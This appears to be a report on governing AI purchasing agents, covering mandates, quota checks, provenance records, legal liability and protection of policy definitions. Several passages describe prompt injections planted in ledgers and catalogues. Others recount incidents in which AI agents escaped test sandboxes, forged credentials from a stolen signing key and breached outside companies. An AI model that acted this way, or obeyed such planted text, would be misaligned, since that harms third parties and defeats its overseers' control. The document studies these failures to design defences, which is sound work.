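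Confirmations have a related weakness, because the facts can change while a person is deciding. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this a stale approval. Suppose agent A has spent €1,500 of the €2,000 quota for confirmed orders when it asks for a €480 desk. Before the manager answers, another order for €350 goes through. Approving the desk would now bring the total to €2,330. The system must either reserve the €480 while she decides or check the quota again after she answers. In a scripted purchasing test without a language model, Peng and Wu's prototype avoided such violations, while two existing governance tools allowed some.

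A rolling total detects only amounts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) track where data came from. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it. The request looks harmless because the tool and the recipient are both acceptable.

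Hossain and colleagues' monitor gives every new file the ancestry of everything that went into it. It then compares the pending action with the user's original restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". They tested it as a gate with two small language models, each in 120 malicious runs. The agents carried out a forbidden action in 52 and 58 runs without the gate, and in 6 and 7 with it. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs with the gate.

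They also asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each person used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about forbidden actions:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
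| the same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. It is uncertain whether organising the facts helped further, since the adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers made 7 wrong approvals out of 30 with each of the two fullest screens. Reviewers who rarely see a forbidden request might also do worse than these volunteers. Still, the manager would probably make a better decision about the fourth shelf if the prompt told her it was part of a €900 system.

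### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, has proposed a more general design in Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*. It starts from the rule that permission for one action doesn't carry over to the next. The system checks each action against the agent's identity, its task and the sensitive resources that the task has already touched. The growing record of those resources can only remove abilities during a task, and the agent needs a newly authorised task to get one back.

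Silverlock describes an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night. It collects a report from a payment processor, reads two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. At the start, it is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. When the report arrives, the system holds it back until every enforcement point has closed the routes to the processor and the support desk. The agent then reads a ledger containing a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The attempt fails, even though the original permission allowed the agent to contact support.

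Silverlock presents a reference architecture and reports no tests. The design can't prevent a leak through a destination that remains open, and broad restrictions will block some harmless work. Silverlock also describes an agent that serves several people with different permissions as an unsolved problem.

The design suits data leaks better than the shelving orders. Each day's scheduled run counts as a new task with its own state, so each of the six daily orders would start with no record of the earlier ones. The firm would still need a counter that persists across tasks.

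### Can anyone list the harms in advance?

All these checks work only for harms that somebody has thought of. Few people writing G1, for example, would have thought of shelves that arrive in six parcels. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish uncertainties, which designers can study with evidence, from unknowns, which appear only once a system is in use. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) also expresses doubt that any list of technical controls can neutralise every threat, partly because new risks arise when an agent combines capabilities.

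A partial list is still useful because each check needs only the entries that concern it. The query that caught the €3,000 quota uses one harm and one acceptance, so adding fifty more harms wouldn't change its answer about wasted spending. Hossain and colleagues also provide some evidence for specific entries. Their full monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without the comparison with the user's restriction, it caught 30, and false alarms on 120 harmless cases rose from 5 to 15.

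Some limits also work against harms that nobody has listed. The €1,000 quota caps the money that agent A can waste, even in ways nobody has imagined, but it does not protect the employee's address.

The objection is strongest against a firm that treats a blank entry as proof of safety. If the query on acceptances returns nothing for a grant, the grant may be harmless, or nobody may have examined it. The firm should record who assessed each grant and when, and treat a grant without an assessment as unknown. Refusing everything unknown would block some harmless work. When Hossain and colleagues gave their monitor incomplete records and blocked every unknown case, the agent finished only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. They suggest sending such cases to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing.

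## Who is responsible when an authorised agent causes harm?

No set of limits will prevent all harm, and people will ask who is responsible when harm occurs. Order 17 was for €180 of toner that fits none of the firm's printers. Suppose this time that the firm does have a list of compatible cartridges, which agent A checks before it buys toner. The firm replaced its printers in February. A clerk in the IT department was supposed to update the list but didn't. On 3 March the office assistant asked for toner, and agent A bought cartridges for the old printers.

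"Who is responsible?" could mean any of four questions:

| Question | Answer for order 17 | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the loss? | agent A, the assistant and the clerk all contributed | what would have happened otherwise |
| Who had the task of preventing it? | the clerk | who assigned which job to whom |
| Who deserves blame? | the clerk, unless nobody told him about the new printers | what each person knew or should have known |
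| Who is legally liable? | the firm, which owes Alder €180 | contracts and the law |

The firm has to pay Alder even if nobody did anything wrong, because Alder delivered what agent A ordered. Agent A helped cause the loss but has no money to pay for it.

A single "responsible for" link in the graph would mix up these answers. One person might use the link to record who maintains the list, and another to record who has to pay. A search for the party that owes Alder money could then return the clerk. The firm therefore needs a separate link for each question. Blame and liability are judgements, so the graph should also record who made them and when. A reasoner shouldn't infer them from the other links.

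### Recording the order in PROV-O

W3C's *PROV-O* (2013) is a standard vocabulary, written in OWL, for recording where something came from and who was involved. It has three main classes: activities, which take place over a period of time; entities, which activities use or produce; and agents, which bear some responsibility for an activity or entity. Agents can be people, organisations or software, so agent A and the purchasing manager both count as agents.

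Here is order 17 in Turtle, a text format for triples, without the header:

```
ex:order-17
   a prov:Activity ;
   prov:startedAtTime "2026-03-03T10:15:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime ;
   prov:used ex:toner-request, ex:cartridge-list, ex:grant-G1 ;
   prov:wasAssociatedWith ex:agent-A .

ex:agent-A
   a prov:SoftwareAgent ;
   prov:actedOnBehalfOf ex:purchasing-manager .

ex:purchasing-manager
   a prov:Agent ;
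   prov:actedOnBehalfOf ex:firm .

ex:toner-request
   a prov:Entity ;
   prov:wasAttributedTo ex:office-assistant .

ex:cartridge-list
   a prov:Entity ;
   prov:generatedAtTime "2026-01-12T09:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime ;
   prov:wasAttributedTo ex:IT-clerk .
```

"wasAssociatedWith" connects the order to agent A, and "actedOnBehalfOf" connects agent A to its principal. The manager is a plain "Agent" because PROV-O has subclasses for people, organisations and software but none for a job position.

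The short form of "actedOnBehalfOf" doesn't include an order. If agent A also bought supplies for the facilities manager, the graph would contain two of these links, and an auditor couldn't tell which manager order 17 was for. PROV-DM, the data model behind PROV-O, solves this with an optional field on the delegation link that specifies the activity it covers. The link can also have a type. In a W3C example, a programmer acts for a researcher under "line-management", and the researcher acts for a funder under a "contract".

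PROV-O also has a class for plans, which are steps an agent intends to take towards a goal. A mandate sets limits instead of steps, so the example treats grant G1 as an ordinary entity that the order used.

W3C defines delegation as assigning both authority and responsibility for a specific activity, but the delegator keeps some of the responsibility. PROV-DM gives the example of a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All four are responsible "in some way", and W3C deliberately leaves open who bears responsibility and to what degree. PROV-O can therefore supply only evidence for answering the four questions.

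### From the order to the risk acceptance

PROV-O has no terms for permissions or risks, so the firm has to combine it with the links in its own graph. Those links lead from order 17 through grant G1 to the manager's mandate, which was in force on 3 March, and to the finance director's acceptance of wasted spending. If nobody has tampered with the log, this record is good evidence that the order was within the grant and that the director had agreed that the firm would bear such losses. The record also shows that agent A used a list from January. It doesn't prove that agent A was under the firm's control, since a thief with agent A's key would leave the same record.

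The trace also doesn't show why agent A chose those cartridges. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* points out that a log can show a tool call without showing which commitments, uncertainties and interpretations made the call seem appropriate. Agent A may have relied on the old list, or ignored it and guessed.

The clerk's mistake is also missing from the PROV-O record, because PROV-O describes activities that took place and failing to update a list isn't one. The clerk appears only as the author of a January list that was correct when he wrote it. To find the omission, the auditor needs a separate record of the clerk's duty, such as an ODRL obligation to update the list within a week of any change to the printers. A closed-world query would then show that no recorded event fulfils that obligation.

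### Does the principal or the owner answer?

Ferreira proposes that an operative mandate makes its principal answerable for the agent's behaviour, and that the agent's owner is responsible when no principal holds an operative mandate. Under this rule, the purchasing manager is responsible for order 17.

The rule can be read in two ways. Ferreira defines the principal as the party to whom the agent's behaviour is answerable, so the manager is entitled to an account of order 17. This does not mean that she must account for the order to the finance director or to Alder. For the owner, however, the rule concerns who must answer for the agent. The firm should record both who can demand an explanation and who must give one.

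The rule is harder to apply when the owner and the principal belong to different organisations. Suppose a software vendor runs agent A instead of the IT department, while the purchasing manager still holds the mandate. Three incidents give different results:

- **Agent A buys the wrong toner.** The mandate is operative and the order is within G1, so the rule leads to the manager. This is reasonable if the firm was supposed to maintain the list of cartridges.
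- **A faulty update lets agent A bypass the proxy and buy a €4,000 laptop.** The mandate is still operative, so the rule again leads to the manager. But she had forbidden such purchases, and the vendor introduced the fault.
- **Agent A places an order five minutes after the manager revokes the mandate.** The proxy hasn't yet received the revocation. No mandate is operative, so the rule leads to the vendor. That is unfair if the firm had insisted on a ten-minute delay to avoid interruptions.

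Ferreira partly allows for the laptop case, since an owner may still be answerable under the law or through its responsibility for the design, even when somebody else holds the mandate. The rule is therefore a reasonable guide to whom to contact first, but not to who should pay. The contract between the firm and the vendor has to specify who tests updates, who chooses the maximum delay and who bears the losses. If the graph records these terms as duties, an auditor can check them just as they would check the clerk's duties.

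Ferreira also requires every agent to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down. The vendor can then stop agent A from buying more laptops, even if no one has agreed yet who pays for the first one.

### Finding a responsible person

In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation (an industry group that develops identity standards), Bucci, Caballero and colleagues argue that identity is most useful for finding a responsible party, and that an AI agent can never be that party. They compare an agent's identifier to a car's serial number. If someone drives into the back of your car, their car's serial number is of little interest. An agent's identifier may help to stop that agent, but a malicious person can start another one that behaves the same way.

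Bucci and colleagues argue partly that punishment doesn't work on agents as it does on people. It isn't clear, for example, that a language model would care about being fired. Arbel and colleagues, by contrast, want the law to be able to penalise AI agents that persist and have coherent goals. The two groups are partly discussing different agents, since Bucci and colleagues stress that many exist for only minutes or seconds.

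The draft traces responsibility through a delegation chain. Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol, and Carol to Dave. If Dave misuses the permission, Alice holds Bob responsible, Bob holds Carol responsible, and Carol holds Dave responsible. Alice doesn't need to know who Dave is, since each party only has to know whom it delegated to.

This works for people and companies, but not when the chain passes through AI agents, because the draft itself argues that an agent can't be the responsible party. Suppose agent B orders too much paper under a sub-mandate from agent A. The manager can't hold agent A responsible for choosing agent B, so she has to answer for the delegation herself or look to someone outside the chain, such as the vendor. Bucci and colleagues list the person who gave the agent its task, the providers of the agent and its model, and the developer as candidates, but don't say how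 to choose among them.

The draft also identifies facts that ordinary logs omit. If Alice gives Carol access to a file because Bob asked her to, the log records Alice's change but not Bob's request. If Carol later misuses the file and Alice doesn't know her, Alice has nobody to hold responsible. In the office-supplies example, the firm should record both who asked the manager to add a supplier to the mandate and who signed the change.

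The draft contains another argument against the manager's decision to stop agent B from delegating. Bucci and colleagues warn that a party that can't delegate may share its credentials or relay requests for someone else, and either workaround hides who made the request. For example, if agent B gave its key to a price-comparison program, the log would record the program's actions as agent B's. Giving the program its own narrow sub-mandate would let the log distinguish them, but the firm would then have to manage longer chains of delegation.

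### When a forbidden order still binds the firm

Alder wants to be paid regardless of what the firm's graph contains. Whether the firm must pay can depend on agency law, which determines when one party's actions bind another. Common-law systems distinguish actual authority from apparent authority, either of which can bind the principal. Actual authority covers what the principal's instructions authorise when read reasonably. Apparent authority exists when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent is authorised.

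Actual authority may be narrower than the limits in a mandate. A legal commentary on Mondaq warns that a machine-readable set of permissions is not the same as legal authority. In its example, a system records permission to spend up to $500 on office supplies, but the record doesn't settle whether the agent may change brands, buy from an unfamiliar seller, pay for express delivery or sign up for a subscription.

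In another of its examples, a user tells an agent to reorder the usual toner. The usual item is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from a new seller and pays extra for overnight delivery. The purchase follows the agent's substitution rule and stays below the spending limit, but the user may still argue that "the usual toner" did not cover it. According to Mondaq, such disputes become more likely as agents make more of the choices. A user who picks the product, seller and price, and leaves only the checkout to the software, has much less to dispute.

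Grant G1 has the same gap because it limits suppliers and amounts but not brands. If the manager had told agent A to buy only the firm's usual brand, the agent could place an order for another brand that passed every test in the mandate, even though it had no actual authority to do so.

An agent's apparent authority may be wider than its mandate. Suppose the manager told Alder in January that agent A would be buying for the firm, but didn't mention any limit. The firm has since paid for dozens of agent A's orders, some of them close to €500. Agent A then orders a €620 chair on Alder's public website, where the proxy can't stop it. The mandate forbids the purchase, but Alder has never seen it and has good reason to trust the order. Alder would have a strong argument that the firm must pay, because the firm chose to use agent A and could have told Alder about the limit, which Alder had no way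 of discovering.

The impression of authority has to come from the firm, so a message from agent A saying that it may spend €10,000 wouldn't be enough. Alder also can't rely on authority that it knew, or should have known, was missing. Sending suppliers a copy of the mandate therefore has a legal benefit as well as a technical one, because a supplier that has received the €500 limit can't easily claim that it believed there was none.

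The firm can also become bound later by ratifying the purchase, which means approving it once it knows the facts. A signed log entry like Racioppi's would be evidence of approval, and so might keeping and using the chair. The law could therefore treat the firm as having ratified a purchase that never passed through the proxy, which *Mandato* doesn't allow.

These doctrines developed for agents that are people or companies. A program isn't a legal person, so a court could treat agent A as a tool and its order as the firm's own act. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and held the airline liable. However, the case concerned negligent misrepresentation, not an agent's authority to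 buy something. Mondaq considers the old doctrine relevant to purchasing agents but expects the facts to be harder. It leaves future decisions to settle whether the user's or the seller's view of an instruction should prevail.

### Scoring the causes

Several parties can cause the same harm, so it may seem natural to measure how much each contributed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility for this purpose. If an act is a cause of an outcome, its score is

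$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the least number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that act alone. An act that isn't a cause scores 0. In an election that a candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's supporters is decisive, so $k = 0$ and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people have to change their votes before any one vote is decisive, so each supporter scores 1/6.

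The same calculation works for a broken budget. Suppose a fault has frozen the shared counter for the €1,000 quota, and sub-agents B and C place orders at the same moment. If an order either goes ahead in full or doesn't happen, the scores for breaking the budget are:

| Already spent | Agent B's order | Agent C's order | Total | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €850 | €180 | €180 | €1,210 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
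| €700 | €180 | €180 | €1,060 | 1 | 1 |
| €850 | €180 | €20 | €1,050 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, either order alone would break the budget. Removing agent B's order changes the outcome only if agent C's order is removed too, so $k = 1$ and each order scores 1/2. In the second row, both orders are needed to break the budget, so removing either one prevents the overspend and each scores 1.

These scores can't be used to divide damages, because they aren't shares of a whole. They add up to 1 in the first row but 2 in the second. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the same two results for lightning and an arsonist's match. Each scores 1/2 if either could have started a forest fire alone, and 1 if the fire needed both.

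The scores also take little account of the size of each order. In the third row, agent C's €20 order scores 0 because it couldn't exceed the budget alone. But suppose the model also allows the amounts to vary. If agent B had ordered only €140 of supplies, the total without agent C would have been €990, and agent C's €20 would have taken it over budget. Agent C's score therefore rises from 0 to 1/2, although the actual orders haven't changed. Halpern finds the same effect with blocks of votes. He calls the definition "naive", suggests that weights might improve it, and notes that legal uses may need something different.

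Courts have their own rules for dividing losses, based on contracts, fault and statute. They may hold each of two wrongdoers liable for the entire loss. In this example, dividing the loss between agents B and C would make no difference, because the firm would pay both shares.

The scores are more useful for finding weak points. A working counter would have kept spending within budget in all three rows, so the frozen counter scores 1 in each. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure this way to test how well a system tolerates faults. A high score for one component means its failure may be enough to cause the harm, so the firm could add a second, independent check on spending.

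Causal models can also include omissions. For order 17, the model would have a variable for whether the clerk updated the list. The loss wouldn't have happened if he had, so his omission is a cause. But the finance director could have updated the list too, so by the same test the director's omission is also a cause. Halpern describes a refinement that considers only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. Customs, moral rules and legal standards help determine what is normal. Updating the list was the clerk's job, so only the alternative in which he does it counts as normal. The modeller therefore has to know who had the task before the model can single out the clerk.

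Blame has its own measure in this scheme. It is the expected degree of responsibility, given what a person thought possible before acting:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_i \Pr(i) \times \text{responsibility in situation } i$$

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten, in which only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The shooter with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each shooter considers every rifle equally likely to be loaded, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

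Suppose the clerk put off updating the list until after a week's holiday, and thought there was a 10% chance that anyone would order toner while he was away. His degree of blame is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$. If a toner request was already waiting in a queue that he was supposed to read, he should have assigned a much higher probability, and using that probability makes his degree of blame higher too. The formula works with either probability, so somebody has to decide which is appropriate. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions, so the result doesn't measure moral blame.

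### Meta and Irregular

On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its AI models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026), a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an independent testing company that Meta uses. The misconfiguration had given the model internet access. Mann cites an unnamed source for the claim that the model also changed the company's internal systems, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Huo (2026) calls Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, and the breached company remained unnamed.

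Meta names only one cause of the breach, Irregular's mistake. The model's own actions and the security vulnerability it exploited were also causes. If the breach needed all three, each scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, so Irregular's mistake doesn't reduce the part played by Meta's model. The vulnerability's score alone wouldn't mean that the breached company should bear part of the loss.

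Meta's account implies that Irregular was responsible for keeping the test environment isolated from the internet. Meta supplied the model and used Irregular's services, so it may also have had duties to help prevent the breach, such as checking the isolation beforehand or making sure someone could stop the test. Their contract would be the first place to check what each had agreed to do.

Blame depends on what each company knew when the test took place. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed similar incidents in the weeks before Meta's announcement. If the test came after those disclosures, Meta and Irregular had a specific warning to check their isolation. If it came earlier, blame depends on whether they should have foreseen the danger without that warning.

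Ferreira's rule probably makes Meta answerable. An owner can run an agent through an operator, and Irregular may have been Meta's operator for the test. If the test was also run on Meta's behalf, Meta was both owner and principal, so it would be answerable whether or not a mandate was operative. The draft by Bucci and colleagues is less decisive because it counts both providing the model and giving it the task as possible grounds for responsibility. Meta provided the model, but Irregular may have given it the task.

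Apparent authority is of little use to the breached company, because it never agreed to deal with the model. Its claim would more likely rest on negligence or laws against unauthorised access. The contract between Meta and Irregular might decide which of them ultimately bears the cost, but it wouldn't normally limit the claims of a company that hadn't signed it. A mandate that restricted the model to the test environment would show that Meta hadn't authorised the attack, but not that Meta had taken enough care to prevent it.

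The division of duties looks different in OpenAI's case. Reuters reports that OpenAI's agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, not through a configuration error. With no partner's mistake to blame, the duty of prevention seems to fall on whoever decided that the test environment was secure enough for that agent.

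## Do recorded limits bind the agent, and who may change them?

A mandate can say that an agent must stay in a test environment, but the environment still needs a mechanism to stop it from leaving. Lee and Lee, of Korea Trade Network, discuss the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a package mirror, an internal server that supplies software. They turned the mirror into a message channel, then exploited unknown vulnerabilities in it and in Hugging Face's systems. On Lee and Lee's reading, the agents were contained by what the environment could enforce, not by the task OpenAI had set them.

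Instructions have some effect. OpenAI ran that evaluation without the standing instructions and several other safeguards its products use. According to its incident report, the production software and instructions can make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But they only make the behaviour rarer, so if the firm wants no unattended order above €200, it needs a check outside agent A.

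### A duty in the prompt and a duty at the tool

Lee and Lee cite tests of a proxy for MCP, the tool protocol that *Mandato* also uses. When the rules were stated only in the prompt, the rate of unauthorised tool calls was between 48.5% and 68.5%. It fell to between 4.0% and 37.0% when the prompt listed the allowed tools, and to zero when the proxy hid all other tools.

Hiding a tool doesn't help if the agent needs the tool but shouldn't see everything it returns. For example, agent A may need Birch's tracking tool to find out when the home worker's chair will arrive, but the tool's record also contains her address. The firm can write an ODRL duty to remove the address, but the standard doesn't assign any software to carry it out.

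Lee and Lee built software that does. It compiles the duty into a constraint on the tool call, and a gateway between the tool and the language model then deletes the protected fields from each result. They tested it on certificates of origin, the trade documents from their delegation example, in which the protected fields identify the companies involved. In 105 test cases, the results were:

| How the system applied the duty | Cases in which a protected value reached the model's input |
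|---|---|
| stated it in the prompt | 105 of 105 |
| controlled which tools the agent could see | 105 of 105 |
| deleted the fields from the tool's result | 0 of 105 |

The 105 out of 105 doesn't measure disobedience, because no language model took part in this test and a sentence in a prompt can't remove a value from a document, however obedient the model is. The zero is more informative, because the software had to derive the right constraint from the duty and apply it without deleting permitted fields, which it did. With 105 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence.

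Lee and Lee then tested nine model configurations behind the gateway, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. With the duty only in the prompt, the protected value reached the model in all 439 counted calls. The models repeated it in 56 of 219 answers to adversarial requests, and 47 of those 56 came from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. With the constraint in place, no protected value reached any model. The models completed 219 of 220 ordinary tasks with or without the constraint.

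Three of the nine configurations never revealed a value, but I think even a model that never does so needs the gateway, because the value remains in the model's context, where a later step or a planted instruction could use it. Refusing a request doesn't reliably protect the value either. In a separate study of 895 adversarial trials, models leaked a protected value in 52, and 27 of those leaks were refusals that quoted the value.

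The gateway protects only the fields that somebody has named. Lee and Lee prepared sixteen harder cases in which the protected value was in free text or a scanned attachment, could be worked out from permitted fields, or appeared only as a fragment. The gateway let the value through in all seven cases where a simple text search could find it. Lee and Lee didn't score the other nine. In the office-supplies example, the gateway would delete the employee's address field but miss a delivery note such as "leave with the neighbour at 14 Mill Lane". Lee and Lee haven't measured how often real trade documents contain such text. The manager's €200 limit is an easier case, because the amount has its own field.

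The check must also use current information. In Lee and Lee's test system, looking up the agreement and any revocation before every action added about 20 milliseconds per tool call, or one second over a fifty-step plan. Storing each answer for five seconds removed nearly all the delay, but the system then approved 99 more requests after the revocation. A version that looked up only the agreement approved all 439 requests in the thirty seconds after a revocation, because the data-exchange software records revocations in a separate register. A firm could easily make the same mistake by checking that mandate M exists without checking the list of revoked mandates.

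### Who makes a rule binding

If agent A could edit mandate M, it could raise its own ceiling, and even the best enforcement would be useless. Lee and Lee therefore propose that an agent is always subject to policy and never its author, where "author" means whoever makes a rule binding, not whoever writes the text. Agent A may draft a new grant, but the grant has no force until the manager publishes it.

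They state the consequence as a proposition. Let $M$ be the authorisation state, which consists of the published policies and the vocabulary they use, and let $\Sigma_A$ be the set of actions available to the agent. The proposition has four conditions:

1. Publishing is not one of the agent's actions, so $\text{publish} \notin \Sigma_A$.
2. The publishing system accepts a draft only with an approval from a separate approval service.
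3. No sequence of the agent's actions can produce such an approval.
4. Every agreement uses the policy that the provider has stored at that moment, whatever text the other side sends.

If all four hold, then for every finite sequence $\sigma$ of the agent's actions

$$\sigma(M) = M$$

and every right that the agent holds was in $M$ when the agent received it. In access-control systems in general, no algorithm can always determine whether someone could eventually obtain a given right. Here the answer is immediate, because the agent has no action that changes the rules. Lee and Lee call the proposition "shallow by design", so most of the work lies in making the conditions true.

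If agent A knew the manager's password for the mandate system, publishing would be one of its actions and the first condition would fail. If it could steal the approval service's signing key, it could forge an approval, and the third condition would fail. This is plausible, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident stole the package mirror's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials. Lee and Lee assume that the trusted components remain secure, and none of their experiments attacks the first three conditions.

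They did test the fourth condition, in twelve negotiations between a provider's software and a consumer's. In the office-supplies example, this condition would fail if Alder's system adopted whatever spending limit agent A wrote into its request. When the consumer asked for wider permissions than the provider had published, the provider replied with its own stored policy, and the consumer's software rejected the reply because it didn't match the request. The three negotiations that ended in agreement all used the stored policy. However, when the provider widened its policy, a request that quoted the old offer received the wider terms, although the agent hadn't created a right itself.

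### Influence over the approver

The proposition doesn't rule out a change to $M$ that the agent causes indirectly, such as when agent A drafts a €400 limit and the manager approves it without reading it. The IETF draft by Liu and colleagues has the same weakness, because the agent proposes the rule and the user only consents to it.

Lee and Lee argue that an attacker may be able to influence both the agent that drafts a policy and the agent that the policy binds. The two are often different programs, but a drafting agent with no reason of its own to favour wider limits could still be manipulated into proposing them. It has to read the data that its policy will cover, and even a column name can contain a planted instruction. In the office-supplies example, Birch could put such an instruction in its product catalogue, and the agent that drafts the firm's purchasing rules might then propose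 a higher limit for Birch.

Lee and Lee would therefore help the approver by showing her only what has changed since the published version, and by having software flag changes that expand access or weaken a duty. Two people would review each flagged draft. Each person could handle only a limited number of flagged drafts in a given period, so that a backlog would lead to a queue instead of careless approvals. Each approval would be valid once and only for the exact text that the reviewers saw, so that nobody could alter the draft afterwards.

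### Ninety edits to one policy

How much could a bad edit change, and would the software flag it? To find out, Lee and Lee made 90 separate edits to their certificate-of-origin agreement. They fixed the edits' specification and the analysis in advance, then evaluated a complete set of 344,512 possible requests before and after each edit. The requests covered seven requesters, eight purposes and eight actions. Two of the actions always disclose the same information, while the other six can each apply to 1,025 different selections of fields:

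$$7 \times 8 \times (2 + 6 \times 1{,}025) = 344{,}512$$

Of the 90 edits, 75 changed which requests the policy allowed or what duties applied. The check of the policy text used six conditions, such as whether an edit adds a permission or removes a prohibition. Some conditions can be read narrowly or broadly. For example, "removes a prohibition" can mean only deleting it or weakening it in any way.

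| Type of edit | Number of edits | Changed access or duties | Missed by the narrow text check | Missed by the broad text check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add a permission | 15 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| loosen a condition | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| remove or narrow a prohibition | 24 | 19 | 18 | 0 |
| remove, disable or narrow a duty | 13 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| change who receives a permission | 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| relax a limit on delegation | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
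| reclassify a field | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **total** | **90** | **75** | **39** | **6** |

The narrow check missed many edits that a person would call a weakening. For example, if someone changed "no orders from Cedar" to "no orders from Cedar above €150", the narrow check would pass the edit because the prohibition would still be there, but the broad check would flag it. The broad check makes more work for reviewers, since it also flagged all fifteen edits that had no effect, while the narrow check flagged two of them.

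Neither reading caught the six edits that only reclassified a field. Moving one of the certificate's identity fields, such as the name of the company receiving the goods, into the class for public facts left the policy's text unchanged. But the system then allowed 80 requests it had previously denied, and the anonymising duty removed two fields instead of three.

Lee and Lee chose the edits and the number of each type, so 75 out of 90 isn't an estimate of how often edits are harmful in practice. The policy evaluator was their own model of the rules, not the data-exchange software, and one author wrote the edit generator, the evaluator and the checks. The result about reclassification is still sound, because a program that reads only the policy can't detect a change made somewhere else, however often such changes occur.

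### Why definitions are part of the policy

The firm's graph has the same vulnerability. Suppose its policy requires the gateway to remove "personal data" from every record before agent A sees it, and the ontology lists home addresses as personal data. Someone then moves home addresses to the class "delivery details". The gateway still removes everything classed as personal data, but agent A now receives the employee's address.

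Spending limits can change in the same way. If the firm's definition of "amount" includes delivery, an order for a €190 chair with €40 delivery comes to €230 and needs the manager's confirmation. If a clerk changes the definition to exclude delivery, agent A may place the same order without confirmation. The manager's signature on mandate M remains valid because nobody has changed the mandate, and none of the eight fields in Racioppi's format identifies the definitions the manager relied on.

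The containment test of Salas and colleagues would miss both changes too, because the old and new policies are identical.

Lee and Lee point out that the policy's dependence on the ontology is presented as an advantage of AgenticRei, the system built on the policy language Rei, because extending the ontology updates the policy. This is convenient when the firm adds a new type of printer paper to its office supplies, since the existing rules apply straight away. But whoever can add "business service" to office supplies can also change what the agent is allowed to buy. The right to edit a definition therefore needs the same protection as the right to edit a rule that uses it.

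Security researchers have long recognised this problem with classified documents. The Bell–LaPadula model, a classic set of rules for protecting them, assumes that nobody changes a document's label while it is in use, and researchers treat lowering a label as needing its own authorisation. Lee and Lee want to restore that principle for agents. They would keep every classification in a central registry, send any change to two reviewers, and list the existing agreements that use the field so that somebody can recheck them. With this rule added, the check flagged all six reclassifications. The registry doesn't exist yet, and only their test software models it.

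The header of an ODRL policy needs the same treatment, because changing one of its links to a definition alters the meaning of the rules below it. Lee and Lee haven't tested such edits. The manager could most simply protect mandate M by signing a fixed version of the ontology together with the grants. She would then have to review her mandate whenever a definition it uses changes, but not when someone corrects the entry for an unrelated product.

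### How many approvers would it take?

In a dataspace with many organisations, a central team might have to review every flagged draft. Let $N$ be the number of organisations, $\lambda$ the number of drafts each submits per period, $\pi$ the share of drafts that are an asset's first policy and always need review, and $e$ the share of the others that the software flags. If there are $K$ approvers and each can review $C$ drafts per period, the queue stays under control when

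$$N\lambda\,[\pi + (1-\pi)e] \le KC$$

Lee and Lee set $C$ at 20 and $e$ at 0.71. At the lowest draft rate they considered, with each organisation submitting one draft every five periods and 5% of drafts being first policies, one approver can serve

$$\frac{20}{0.2 \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.71)} \approx 138$$

organisations. At the highest rate, with one draft per period and only first policies, one approver can serve 20. This is the source of their estimate of one approver per 20 to 138 participants.

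The estimate depends heavily on the 71%, which comes from an earlier collection of 380 drafts. Lee and Lee had written 290 of those drafts as attacks. They calculate that if 90% of drafts were harmless and a tenth of those changed a classification, the software would send about 17% to a person. Using 17% in the formula raises the result from 138 organisations to about 470. But the 71% also comes from the narrow reading of the conditions, and nobody has measured how much work the broad reading would create.

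If each organisation reviewed its own drafts, the central team would handle only changes to classifications, the vocabulary and the checking software. The saving depends on how common those changes are. They made up 34% of the earlier collection, and at that rate three central approvers could serve 292 organisations at the middle draft rate, compared with 100 to 250 if they reviewed all flagged drafts. The office-supplies firm has far fewer drafts to review, but it still has to decide who approves changes to its definitions. The IT clerk who maintains the ontology may not realise that moving an address to another class changes what agent A can see.

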